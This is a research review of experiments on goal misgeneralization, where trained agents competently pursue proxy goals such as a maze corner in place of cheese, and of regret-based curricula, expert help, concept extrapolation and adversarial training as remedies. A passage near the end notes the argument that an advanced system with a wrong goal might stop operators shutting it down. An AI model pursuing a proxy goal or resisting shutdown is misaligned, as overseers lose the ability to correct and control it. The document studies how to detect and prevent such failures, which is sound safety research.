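| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.89 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The exact solver calculates about five times as much regret for the distinguishing level as for the ordinary one. Max-latest estimates zero regret for the distinguishing level, so the adversary would replay the ordinary level instead.

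ACCEL with max-latest did worse here than domain randomization, which kept supplying distinguishing levels at the rate α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage, because the misleading scores affected it even more than they affected robust PLR. Editing would plausibly have this effect, because if ACCEL wrongly ranks an ordinary level at the top, it also makes copies of that level, which compete with distinguishing levels for space in the buffer. The exact solver removed the problem, which suggests that the score was the main cause.

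### Edits that can create distinguishing levels

The main version of ACCEL could not move the cheese. This was a handicap, but it also meant that every copy of a distinguishing level was still a distinguishing level. The researchers compared this way of editing with three others. The percentages below give the chance that a copy of a distinguishing level still comes from the distinguishing type when α is 0.1%.

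| Version of ACCEL | What the 12 edits do | Copies that stay distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (main version) | Never change the type of level | 100% |
| Binomial | Each edit has a one in 12 chance of choosing the type again, using α | about 35% |
| Constant | The last edit always chooses the type again, using α | 0.1% |
| Unrestricted | The last edit puts the cheese in a random place | nearly 100% |

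In Keys and Chests, the last unrestricted edit instead chooses between the two level types with equal probability, so about half of the copies it produces are distinguishing levels.

Constant ACCEL did worse than the main version, and binomial ACCEL fell between the two, as the researchers had predicted. These versions can create distinguishing levels from ordinary ones, but only at the rate α, and they also turn many distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones. Preserving the rare distinguishing levels it found evidently contributed a lot to the main version's success. Binomial ACCEL also failed in Keys and Chests with max-latest, just as the main version did.

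Unrestricted ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization with either score, even when α was zero. This result most clearly shows what a level-generating method can add, because domain randomization and robust PLR cannot correct a proxy that fits every level they receive.

How much outside help this required depends on the task. To move the cheese, the designer only has to let the editor change its position, which takes no knowledge of the corner. The original ACCEL maze experiments already allowed edits to move the goal. In Keys and Chests, however, the edit switches directly to the one arrangement that exposes the proxy, and a designer would be unlikely to include such an edit without already suspecting the problem. The main version's edits also relied on knowledge of the proxy, because the researchers had to know which changes would preserve the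 type of level.

### Longer training and a more prominent dish

The regret-based methods had the advantage of more computation, apart from any benefit of choosing levels well. Every method learned from the same number of steps, but robust PLR and ACCEL also ran the agent in new or edited levels just to score them. Based on the stated settings, they simulated about three times as many steps as domain randomization. On the same type of graphics processor, a run in one of the cheese tasks took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization, and a run in Keys and Chests took about 110 minutes, compared with 60.

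Domain randomization could use the extra time to train for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, where it had done best, by extending its training to 1,500 million steps, 7.5 times the original length. This more than makes up for the extra simulation.

When training continued past 200 million steps with α at 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce the shortfall ε that allows the proxy goal to persist. Further training helped less as α got smaller. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods had been after 200 million. Each result is an average over only three training runs, and nobody ran the same comparison in the other two tasks, where domain randomization had a higher threshold.

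Another experiment varied the number of grids that showed the dish. With one grid each for the dish and the cheese, all the methods were fairly robust, even at small α. Adding dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to teach the wrong goal, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversaries also selected distinguishing levels about as often as before.

This makes sense because a regret score depends on what the mouse achieves, not why it prefers the dish. Extra grids make the dish easier for the network to learn about, but a mouse that goes to a dish without cheese still gets zero return. The experiment also shows that the 1% threshold for domain randomization depends partly on the researchers' choice of six grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise found that an image's colour channels affect which proxy an agent learns, so a threshold measured with one kind of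 input may not apply to another.

### Cheese near the corner, and remaining blind spots

In Maze I, a mouse trained with cheese in a small region near the corner often failed to look for it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a related experiment in Cheese in the Corner. Most training mazes had the cheese exactly in the corner, and the rest had it somewhere within a square region around the corner. The researchers varied the size of this region and tested the mouse with cheese anywhere in the maze.

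Domain randomization led to low test returns at every region size. The regret-based methods selected the exceptions more often than domain randomization did, and in some cases this taught the mouse to fetch distant cheese. Regret alone can't explain those successes, because a mouse that searched only near the corner would have had no regret in any training maze. Whether the mouse learned the broader goal therefore depended on the inductive biases of its network and learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues saw the same kind of generalization in CoinRun when they varied the coin's position over only the last fifth of the level.

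Average test returns can also hide mazes in which an agent still fails. To look for these, the researchers fixed the walls and the mouse's starting position and moved the cheese to each of 122 available squares in turn. They colored each square according to the mouse's return when the cheese was there. As α increased or the training method became more advanced, the mouse generally succeeded with the cheese in more places. But some maps had blind spots, where the mouse still did badly if the cheese was there, even though it did well with the cheese elsewhere.

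A mouse that consistently misses reachable cheese in even one place has a worst-case regret close to 1, so its policy is far from optimal under minimax regret. Its average return may still be high. If it missed the cheese in 5 of the 122 mazes, it would still succeed in about 96% of them. These maps come from one training run per setting and one wall layout, so they show that blind spots exist but not how common they are.

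### An adversary that minimizes return

The researchers also checked whether any adversary that looks for difficult levels would help. They changed the scoring rule in robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL to favor levels where the agent's latest return was lowest, then tested the modified methods in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests.

The buffers quickly filled with levels in which the agent earned nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most values of α, although only about 18% of the ordinary mazes the generators produce are unsolvable, and 7% of the distinguishing ones. The unsolvable share of the buffer was lower when more of the generated mazes were distinguishing, and fell to around 50% at the extreme. (The paper gives α = 0 for this figure, but its description of the trend requires α = 1.) With the regret scores, by contrast, unsolvable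 mazes quickly disappeared from the buffer.

Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they so rarely received a reward to learn from. They therefore failed mainly because they lacked capability. The experiment confirms that regret has a practical advantage over low return as a measure of difficulty, but it can't show which goal an agent would learn if the return-minimizing adversary were limited to solvable mazes.

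### Small mazes, exact solvers and missing replications

The most impressive results depend on exact regret, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes as intractable in complex environments. Even small mazes can be slow to solve. *jaxgmg*, an unfinished open-source library that includes versions of the same three tasks, can generate about 960,000 13-by-13 mazes per second on a laptop but find the shortest paths in only about 1,300 per second. The results for ACCEL with oracle-latest are best read as an estimate of what the method could achieve with a much better regret score than most applications have.

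Max-latest gives a more realistic picture. It worked well in the two cheese tasks but badly in the only task with several stages. It may do worse in larger environments. Mead and colleagues argue that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that this problem grows with the size of the environment. A corner-seeking mouse in a large maze would also be less likely to find distant cheese by accident, so max-latest would have fewer successes to use.

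Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. Their comparison of robust PLR and ACCEL supports this when the regret score is exact. But in Keys and Chests, the more flexible method did worse when its score was misleading. Better search methods are therefore likely to help only if the regret score improves too.

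The tasks also suited this experiment unusually well. The researchers chose each proxy in advance, designed the two types of level to be distinguishable, and let the mouse see the whole maze. They could therefore control α precisely and check what the mouse was pursuing. In a more realistic environment, an agent might have several overlapping proxies, and a level that corrects one could leave another intact.

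No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any test of a UED method on the altered Procgen games. The existing replications, such as *CoinRun* and the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, repeated the original demonstrations of goal misgeneralization and did not try a regret-based curriculum. Repeating the direct test would not take an especially large amount of compute. Its main experiments took about 1,200 hours on a single graphics processor, and the additional ones roughly another 2,700. A test on Procgen would need more compute per run, since each agent in the original demonstrations took about 30 hours on an older processor, but it would show whether the regret-based methods still work when the agent has to learn from pixels in mazes of varying size.

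## Remedies for cases where no training level separates the goals

A regret-seeking adversary can correct a wrong goal only if it can reach a level where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior and the reward in that level is correct, and either condition can fail.

Suppose a designer has a fixed file of 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese in the top left corner, and a simulator that can't move it. With α at zero, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese, so it would fail here.

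Suppose the simulator can move the cheese, but the programmer wrote the reward as +1 for entering the top left square because the cheese had always been there. This rule gives the correct reward in every ordinary maze, but when the adversary moves the cheese, a mouse that fetches it gets no reward. As with the buggy mazes described earlier, the adversary would replay these levels until the mouse learned the wrong goal, which here is reaching the corner.

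In both cases, the missing information has to come from outside the training levels and their rewards. Researchers have tried getting it from experts, unlabelled data from the new environment, and language.

### Asking an expert

In a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, Trinh and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. After training, the first agent could hand over a single move to the expert when a situation looked unfamiliar. The researchers tested each way of deciding when to hand over on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

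Five of the triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, or when its probabilities were spread too evenly over the possible actions. The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the values measured on the training levels. If the most likely action had a probability below 0.4 on 20% of training steps, the 20th percentile would give a threshold of 0.4.

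They compared the triggers with the agent asking for help on the same share of steps, rather than penalizing it for each request, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. All five triggers beat the agent's unaided score, even when it asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly.

But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Its uncertainty also changed little on the new levels. With the threshold set at the 20th percentile of training steps, it asked on almost 20% of test steps, and it would have asked more often if the new levels had made it more uncertain overall.

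A sixth method looked for unusual observations instead, using an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. The detector learns to map training observations into a small sphere, and a new observation's anomaly score is its distance from the centre. This method did only slightly better than the uncertainty triggers when applied to the game's images. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of them.

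However, an agent that asked for help at random did about as well as the best of these methods and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. An expert was making some of the moves, so an improvement over the unaided agent doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because they brought in the expert early, before the agent had run past the coin.

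To measure how much better the timing could be, two further policies were trained directly on the test levels to decide who should act. Both far outperformed the other methods, and even the expert playing alone. The policy that received the game's images called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the first agent's internal representation called the expert mostly near ledges, and less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). No trigger built on that representation can respond to a misplaced coin if the representation does not include the coin.

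For a corner-seeking mouse, asking for help late might do little harm, since it could still walk from the empty corner to the cheese. Asking late would be much worse in a task where the first mistake can't be undone. The agent in this study also learned nothing from the expert's moves, so its goal stayed the same and it would need help again in the next level.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen, and added a penalty for using the expert's help. Each step under the expert's control reduces the return by a fraction c of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 8 in a typical 40-step episode and c is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per step, and leaving the expert in control throughout would halve the return. The researchers scored each method over a range of c values.

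In a comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, no method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking the expert for help at random was again surprisingly strong. Uncertainty triggers significantly outperformed the anomaly detector Deep SVDD in 10 environments, so Deep SVDD's better result in CoinRun did not hold generally. In 10 environments, a decision policy trained with access to the expert and the test levels did substantially better than the best practical method.

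These results are better evidence about capability than about goals. The examples that Danesh and colleagues illustrate use larger mazes, harder CoinRun levels or new block colours at test time. An agent that needs help in a harder level may be pursuing the right goal but lack the skill to reach it. Such an agent is more likely to be uncertain than one that confidently runs past the coin.

### Extrapolating from unlabelled levels

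The replication in *CoinRun* was part of a test of concept extrapolation, which means extending what an agent learned in training to an environment where its old concepts no longer fit. The agent keeps learning in the new environment but gets no reward information there.

After ordinary training with the coin at the far right, the agent explored 50 test levels, moving mostly to the right, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. Both fit the training levels, but they disagree about situations that only occur in the new ones:

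| Situation | Reward in training | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end, touching the coin | Yes | High | High |
| In the middle, touching the coin | Never occurred | Low | High |
| At the right-hand end, no coin there | Never occurred | High | Low |

ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes it only in outline, as a form of diversification. Diversification methods train several models that fit the same labelled data in different ways and then choose one. One published method penalizes models whose predictions on unlabelled data depend on each other.

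A person can then choose between the candidates by looking at one picture of a high-scoring situation for each, which takes a single bit of feedback. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the test levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version needed no human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. Each agent then played 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
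|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

ACE with the human choice gained 12.6 percentage points over the standard agent. The paper's figure of a more than fourfold improvement compares the two agents' leads over the agent that always moves right. The ACE agent's behaviour is better evidence that its goal changed. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It is hard to tell how many of these misses came from a lack of skill without comparing it to an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels.

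The method's main limitation is that it relies on access to the test levels, many of which are distinguishing levels. If the designer could also supply the reward on those levels, ordinary training might be enough, as the experiments of Langosco and colleagues suggest. ACE is therefore useful when the simulator can move the cheese but the reward program is wrong, and it still needs someone to provide the levels. If no such levels exist before deployment, the agent has to explore the real environment before anyone has settled what it should pursue there, which is harmless in CoinRun.

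*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) explains that earlier diversification methods based on disagreement required a separate set of unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution, and proposes a method for classifiers that doesn't. That method would not obviously help the mouse. In every image from a corner maze, "the mouse is at the cheese" and "the mouse is in the corner" are either both true or both false, so two models that had each learned one of these rules would agree on every image.

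A language model could take over part of the human's role. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model to look for scenarios in which a trained agent is likely to fail. It then trains a reward model on the language model's preferences and uses that reward model to train the agent further. This approach depends on the language model identifying the right scenarios and judging them correctly.

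### Stating the goal in language

In a maze where the cheese is always in the corner, a reward of +1 fits both "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", while the instruction "go to the cheese" fits only the first. A sentence can convey much more about the designer's intention than a single number per step. Starace (2023) argued in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam that goal misgeneralization can come from a specification too coarse to distinguish the intended task from others. The project's code, listed on Ecosyste.ms, includes a modified version of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the key".

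Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this approach as influencing the agent's inductive bias. If the mouse receives the same sentence in every maze, it can ignore the sentence without losing any reward. Even if it uses the sentence, a mouse that has met "cheese" only in corner mazes could learn that the word means the corner. The instruction's meaning has to come from another source, such as other tasks that involve cheese or a language model trained on a large amount of text, and the mouse has to carry that meaning over to the maze.

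Experience with a larger agent suggests that this transfer is imperfect. *STEVE-1* (2023) presents a Minecraft agent that people direct with text or a short video. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. *STEVE-1* reports that such mistakes became less common with scale. When asked to look up and punch a tree to get a log, a model trained on less data often looked into the air and punched nothing, while one trained on more data first walked to a tree. These are observations rather than measurements, and the paper recommends studying the effect of scale more closely.

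### Varying the task along with the level

*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, from November 2025, combines stated goals with a regret-based curriculum. Its method, ATLAS, chooses a task and a level together. The tasks are reward machines, small diagrams that track an agent's progress through a series of events and give a reward at the end. One task is to go to a ball and then to a red square. The agent's network receives the diagram, the agent's current position in it, and a view of the five-by-five patch of grid in front of the agent.

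Most random combinations of tasks and levels are impossible, like a task to open a red door in a level without doors. ATLAS uses robust PLR or ACCEL to find combinations that the agent can complete but hasn't mastered. ACCEL's edits can move an object, add a room, or add a step to the task. They can also turn a half-finished attempt into two new problems, one that ends where the agent stopped and one that starts there.

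In the experiments, levels had up to six rooms and tasks up to five steps, with five training runs per method. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost none of a large sample of problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL did much better. Their average solve rates were similar, but ACCEL was more reliable on the worst problems. On a set of 150 hand-designed problems, ACCEL improved faster early on, but both reached comparable final results. ACCEL also did well when it started with only one-room levels, each with one object and a one-step task, and built everything else by editing.

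All of these results measure capability. The researchers did not build in a proxy or test whether a failing agent was competently doing something else. The design might still discourage some proxies. If a level contains a ball and a red square, and the task sometimes names one and sometimes the other, an agent that always goes to the same object or corner will often fail. But an agent can learn a proxy that correlates with the instruction. If every red object in training were a square, for example, the agent could learn to treat "red square" as "anything red". ATLAS makes this mistake unlikely by drawing colours and shapes at random, but its designers had to include that variation and make sure the reward was correct for every combination of task and level.

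Better capability alone could make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the model of what is rewarding is biased, improving the world model helps the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal. A higher solve rate for ATLAS is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it protects against goal misgeneralization.

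### Finding the proxy before deployment

A designer who knew which proxy an agent had learned could change the simulator or the reward before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a method called SYMPOL to try to identify the proxy from a readable policy. SYMPOL trains a decision tree, a series of simple tests that lead to an action, instead of an ordinary neural network. In one grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had learned a solution for that exact layout. They confirmed this by moving the goal and lava, after which the agent got stuck.

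An agent that gets stuck is no longer competent, so this example is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, although the paper presents it as the latter. The example still shows that a person can sometimes find a flaw without a level that separates the goals. A tree that controls a mouse using every square of a 13-by-13 maze as input would probably be much harder to read.

Another possibility is to predict the proxy from the agent's training history. The model in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. It also predicted the preferences of agents trained with distracting objects when fitted to agents trained without them. But the researchers had to fit the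 model to agents they had tested on separated objects, so it could help with the fixed file of corner mazes only if results from a similar environment applied there.

Agents in the same study kept preferences from earlier training, which suggests a way to create a favourable bias. A mouse could first learn to fetch cheese in a simpler simulator that can move the cheese, then learn to navigate the corner mazes. If it already valued cheese highly, it would be less likely to learn about the corner. This extrapolates from experiments with coloured shapes, and a long second stage might still teach the mouse to prefer the corner.

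### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Distinguishing levels in training | Correct reward there | Unlabelled deployment data | Expert or overseer | Favourable inductive bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing levels by regret | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not if worst-case regret gets low enough |
| Asking an expert | No | No | No | Yes, throughout deployment | Only for well-timed requests |
| Concept extrapolation | No | No | Yes | One choice, or none for the prudent version | Yes, one candidate must be right |
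| Stating the goal in language | Not for this task | No | No | No | Yes, the words must keep their meaning |
| Varying tasks and levels together | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not if worst-case regret gets low enough |

An expert is the easiest addition to a regret-seeking adversary. The adversary could cover the levels that the simulator can build, and the expert could help in deployment with the levels it can't. An expert could also improve the adversary's regret estimates during training. In the earlier Keys and Chests example, max-latest estimated zero regret because the mouse had never opened more than one chest. If an expert played the same level and opened all three, the difference between the two returns would reveal the regret that max-latest missed. But a person couldn't play the 1.6 million mazes of a typical run, so this would require an artificial expert or a shortlist of mazes for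 a person to play.

Concept extrapolation could help when the adversary can build distinguishing levels but the reward there is unreliable. Suppose R₀ and R₁ are the two candidate rewards and π₀ is a policy trained on R₀. Instead of using the unreliable reward, the adversary could look for levels θ with a high value of

$$D(\theta)=\max_{\pi} V^{R_1}(\pi;\theta)-V^{R_1}(\pi_0;\theta).$$

D is the regret of π₀ if R₁ is the true goal. If R₀ rewards the corner and R₁ rewards the cheese, D is zero when the cheese is in the corner and about 0.98 when it is 20 moves away, off the mouse's route. The adversary would so find mazes that separate the candidates without knowing which is right, and a person could look at a few of these mazes and choose the right candidate. Random edits to the mazes could supply the unlabelled images needed to learn the candidates. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have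 tested either combination, and the second would still fail if neither candidate matched the designer's intention.

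## How the two research communities came to share the problem

PAIRED appeared in 2020 and the first experiments on goal misgeneralization in 2021, but no one directly tested whether regret-based curricula could prevent agents from learning proxy goals until 2025. AI safety researchers had been asking how a capable system could come to pursue the wrong goal, while curriculum researchers wanted agents to learn faster and cope with unfamiliar situations. Several people had ties to both groups, so the delay probably came more from what each group was measuring than from a lack of contact.

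### Malign failures and the search for them

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem and an analogy with evolution back to at least 2016. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Goals like food and love are easier to pursue than fitness, and for most of human history pursuing them served fitness well enough.

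In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between benign and malign failures, a distinction that Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own. A benign failure is roughly a capability failure, while in a malign failure the system competently works toward an unintended goal. Christiano cared most about malign failures because they systematically favour the system's goals over human ones, though he accepted that incompetence can also be disastrous when the stakes are high.

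One remedy Christiano discussed was adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for situations where the first fails catastrophically, and the first then trains on them. He hoped for an overseer, much smarter than the system in training, that could recognize a malign failure. UED does something similar with mazes, but its adversary needs only an estimate of lost return. This makes the adversary much easier to build, but the estimate doesn't show why the agent failed.

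Safety researchers also tried adversarial training on language. At Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to filter descriptions of injuries out of a text generator's output. One of their techniques was a tool that helped people find the classifier's mistakes, which then became training examples. The researchers wanted to improve worst-case performance for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

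### Proposals for a demonstration

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for when a trained model is itself an optimizer. For example, a network might search through possible plans and pick the one that scores best on some internal criterion, which may differ from the reward it was trained on.

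A few months later, Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent to reach the end of mazes in which a green arrow always marked the end, then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If the agent skilfully navigated to the arrow, its capabilities would have generalized but its objective would not have.

Hubinger worried that such an experiment could be trivial. If the experimenter deliberately makes two goals identical in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. He wanted an environment natural enough to show that the problem isn't limited to artificial cases. The later maze experiments only partly address this concern, since the researchers built the proxy into the training levels.

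Matthew Barnett responded within days by proposing the game that became Keys and Chests. Keys would be scarce in training and plentiful in the test, much as calories were scarce for our ancestors but are now so abundant that craving them can be harmful. He also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. Langosco and colleagues built a version of the game but inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour alone. Barnett's comparison would have been a useful check on their description of that goal.

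Hubinger thought that an agent would need some kind of internal search to show this failure. Rohin Shah, who had developed a similar proposal at Berkeley, disagreed, arguing that an agent could learn rules of thumb that work well in new situations and still pursue the wrong objective. On this view, researchers could study the failure without first working out what happens inside the network.

### The AI Safety Camp project and its change of name

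Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently thought of demonstrating the failure in practice. They met their co-authors through AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on safety projects. Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. The camp and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded the work. Sharkey also had support from the Long Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation.

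David Krueger joined after the team released a first version of the paper. He proposed the definition based on "agents" and "devices" and the Maze I experiment in which the cheese could appear anywhere in a region near the corner. Much of the paper's value for choosing training levels therefore came after the original demonstrations.

The team first called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure". jbkjr (a username) and Langosco (2021) described the experiments in a forum post titled *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey also presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah then proposed the name "goal misgeneralization". The team adopted it for the full paper, which ICML published in 2022, to avoid both confusion with misspecified rewards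 and having two names for one phenomenon.

The full paper also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate the latter. A mouse could run to the corner without searching internally for the best plan. Conversely, a network that does search internally could have the correct goal but pursue it by unacceptable means, like a prediction system that makes its own forecasts come true. A commenter on the forum post *Trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* nevertheless cites the experiments as "previous empirical work demonstrating mesa-optimization".

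The distinction matters less for choosing levels than it might seem, because Theorem 2 limits how much return a policy can lose in the available levels whether or not the network that produces the policy contains an optimizer.

### What the curricula were for

UED aims to help agents learn faster and perform better in unfamiliar situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the papers on PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL for these two aims, both of which concern how well an agent performs a task.

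Dennis and colleagues developed the theory of PAIRED from an older branch of decision theory, which asks how to choose when nobody can say how likely the various circumstances are. They matched each way of choosing levels to a classical rule for such decisions:

| Way of choosing levels | Decision rule | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Insufficient reason: treat all circumstances as equally likely | Laplace |
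| Hostile adversary | Maximin: make the worst outcome as good as possible | Wald |
| PAIRED | Minimax regret: make the largest shortfall as small as possible | Savage |

All these rules assume that the decision-maker knows how good each outcome would be and is uncertain only about the circumstances. In PAIRED, the layout of the maze is uncertain but the value of reaching the goal is known. Researchers working on the theory had no particular reason to ask whether an agent might learn to pursue something other than the goal, although the theory's guarantee turned out to cover that case too.

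In PAIRED's other main experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop while an adversary pushed on its joints. The researchers raised the limit on the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over the first 300 rounds of training. Once a hostile adversary reached full strength, it could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero. PAIRED's adversary had to keep the task feasible, and the resulting robots coped better when the researchers changed the physical conditions. Robustness here meant still being able to hop well under those changes, and the robot had no second goal to pursue.

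The paper on unsupervised environment design (UED) came closest to the safety researchers' concern in its broader impact statement. The statement attributes many risks to AI systems acting unexpectedly in situations their designers had not considered, and the hope was that UED would expose such cases before deployment. This description covers a mouse that ignores moved cheese, but it also covers one that gets stuck, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. The statement also warns that more capable and general systems could increase unemployment and improve automated weapons.

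### People and funding in common

Some of the researchers who developed PAIRED were already involved in AI safety, including Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under control. The project received a gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and Google Research paid for computation. Michael Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, had worked with Russell and Adam Gleave on adversaries that exploit the weaknesses of trained agents, and then on ways to measure how different two reward functions are.

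| Person | Work on curricula or generalization | Work on goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Dennis | Co-author of PAIRED, robust PLR and the refinement of minimax regret | Co-author of the 2025 direct test |
| David Krueger | | Co-author of the 2022 demonstrations and the 2025 test |
| Rohin Shah | Took part in discussions about PAIRED | Named the phenomenon; advised on the 2022 paper and gave feedback on the 2025 one |
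| Robert Kirk | Co-author of the survey of generalization | Gave feedback on the 2022 paper and discussed the 2025 one with its authors |
| Samuel Coward | Co-author of the refinement of minimax regret | Advised on training algorithms for the 2025 test |

Dennis and Krueger connect the two lines of work most directly. Krueger came to the 2025 project from AI safety. His work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to his profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety research programme, supported Karim Abdel Sadek, one of the two lead authors. The paper appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, where specialists in training methods were likely to see it.

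These connections show that the groups knew each other, but we can't tell from an acknowledgement whether an idea passed between them. The papers suggest a more specific reason why the two lines of research met. Langosco and colleagues had found that more varied training levels reduced goal misgeneralization, and hoped that future work would show which kinds of variety help most. A regret-seeking adversary offers a way to find useful variety without knowing in advance which kinds will help.

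### Two views of a failed level

Suppose a mouse fails to get the cheese in a new maze. A curriculum researcher would conclude that the mouse lacks a skill and should practice on this level until it succeeds. A safety researcher would first want to know what the mouse did instead, because better navigation won't help if it went straight to an empty corner.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a capability failure, which risks accidents due to incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They add that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might stop its operators from shutting it down. Nothing in the maze experiments comes close to this, so the argument about severity depends on reasoning about more capable systems.

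Abdel Sadek and colleagues, citing Ngo and co-authors, warn that a training method that makes capabilities more robust without correcting the goal could make the outcome worse. This is a possible objection to unsupervised environment design (UED), if a curriculum raises solve rates but misses the levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to different behavior.

Regret can't fully represent this difference in severity, because it measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result and not whether it does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which cites the 2025 test, develops this criticism. It introduces two other reference points. The baseline value V_base is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V_orth is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, as if the benefits of past and future human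 activity had disappeared. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number from 0 to 1, if

$$V \;\le\; V_{\text{base}}-\eta\,(V_{\text{base}}-V_{\text{orth}}).$$

In the paper's grid-world example, people have already moved the world toward a state they like and will keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 9 has done some good, one that achieves 7 has done some harm, and one that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of what people would otherwise have had. The highest conceivable value is 10, so all three agents might have positive regret, and regret alone doesn't show where harm begins.

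By this standard, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner is harmless, because the corner-seeking mouse earns a return of 0, the same as if there were no mouse. Its regret is close to 1 only because it could have fetched the cheese. If the mouse also broke something on its way to the corner, and the reward function counted this as −5, its regret would rise to nearly 6, and an adversary would be much more likely to choose that maze. Regret can therefore direct training toward harmful failures, provided the designer has included the harm in the reward.

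### Whether stronger models make stronger adversaries

Many safety problems seem likely to get worse as AI systems become more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope their approach will improve instead, because more capable systems should also make more capable adversaries.

The argument is plausible for the search itself, but a better search can't compensate for a simulator that never moves the cheese or a score that doesn't detect the failure. In PAIRED, two corner-seeking agents would still get the same score however well they navigated. A stronger antagonist helps only if it pursues the intended goal in at least some mazes where the protagonist doesn't.

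Christiano had raised a more general problem with adversarial training in 2018. An adversary may miss some failures however long it searches. He gave the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. Doubling the search time would then reveal only about one more failure, while the world outside training is complex enough to produce many more. Nobody knows whether failures in real systems follow such a pattern. If they do, an adversary would have to improve enormously to make a modest difference. He suggested helping the adversary, for example by giving it tools that reveal what is happening inside the trained network, which the adversaries in the maze experiments did not have.

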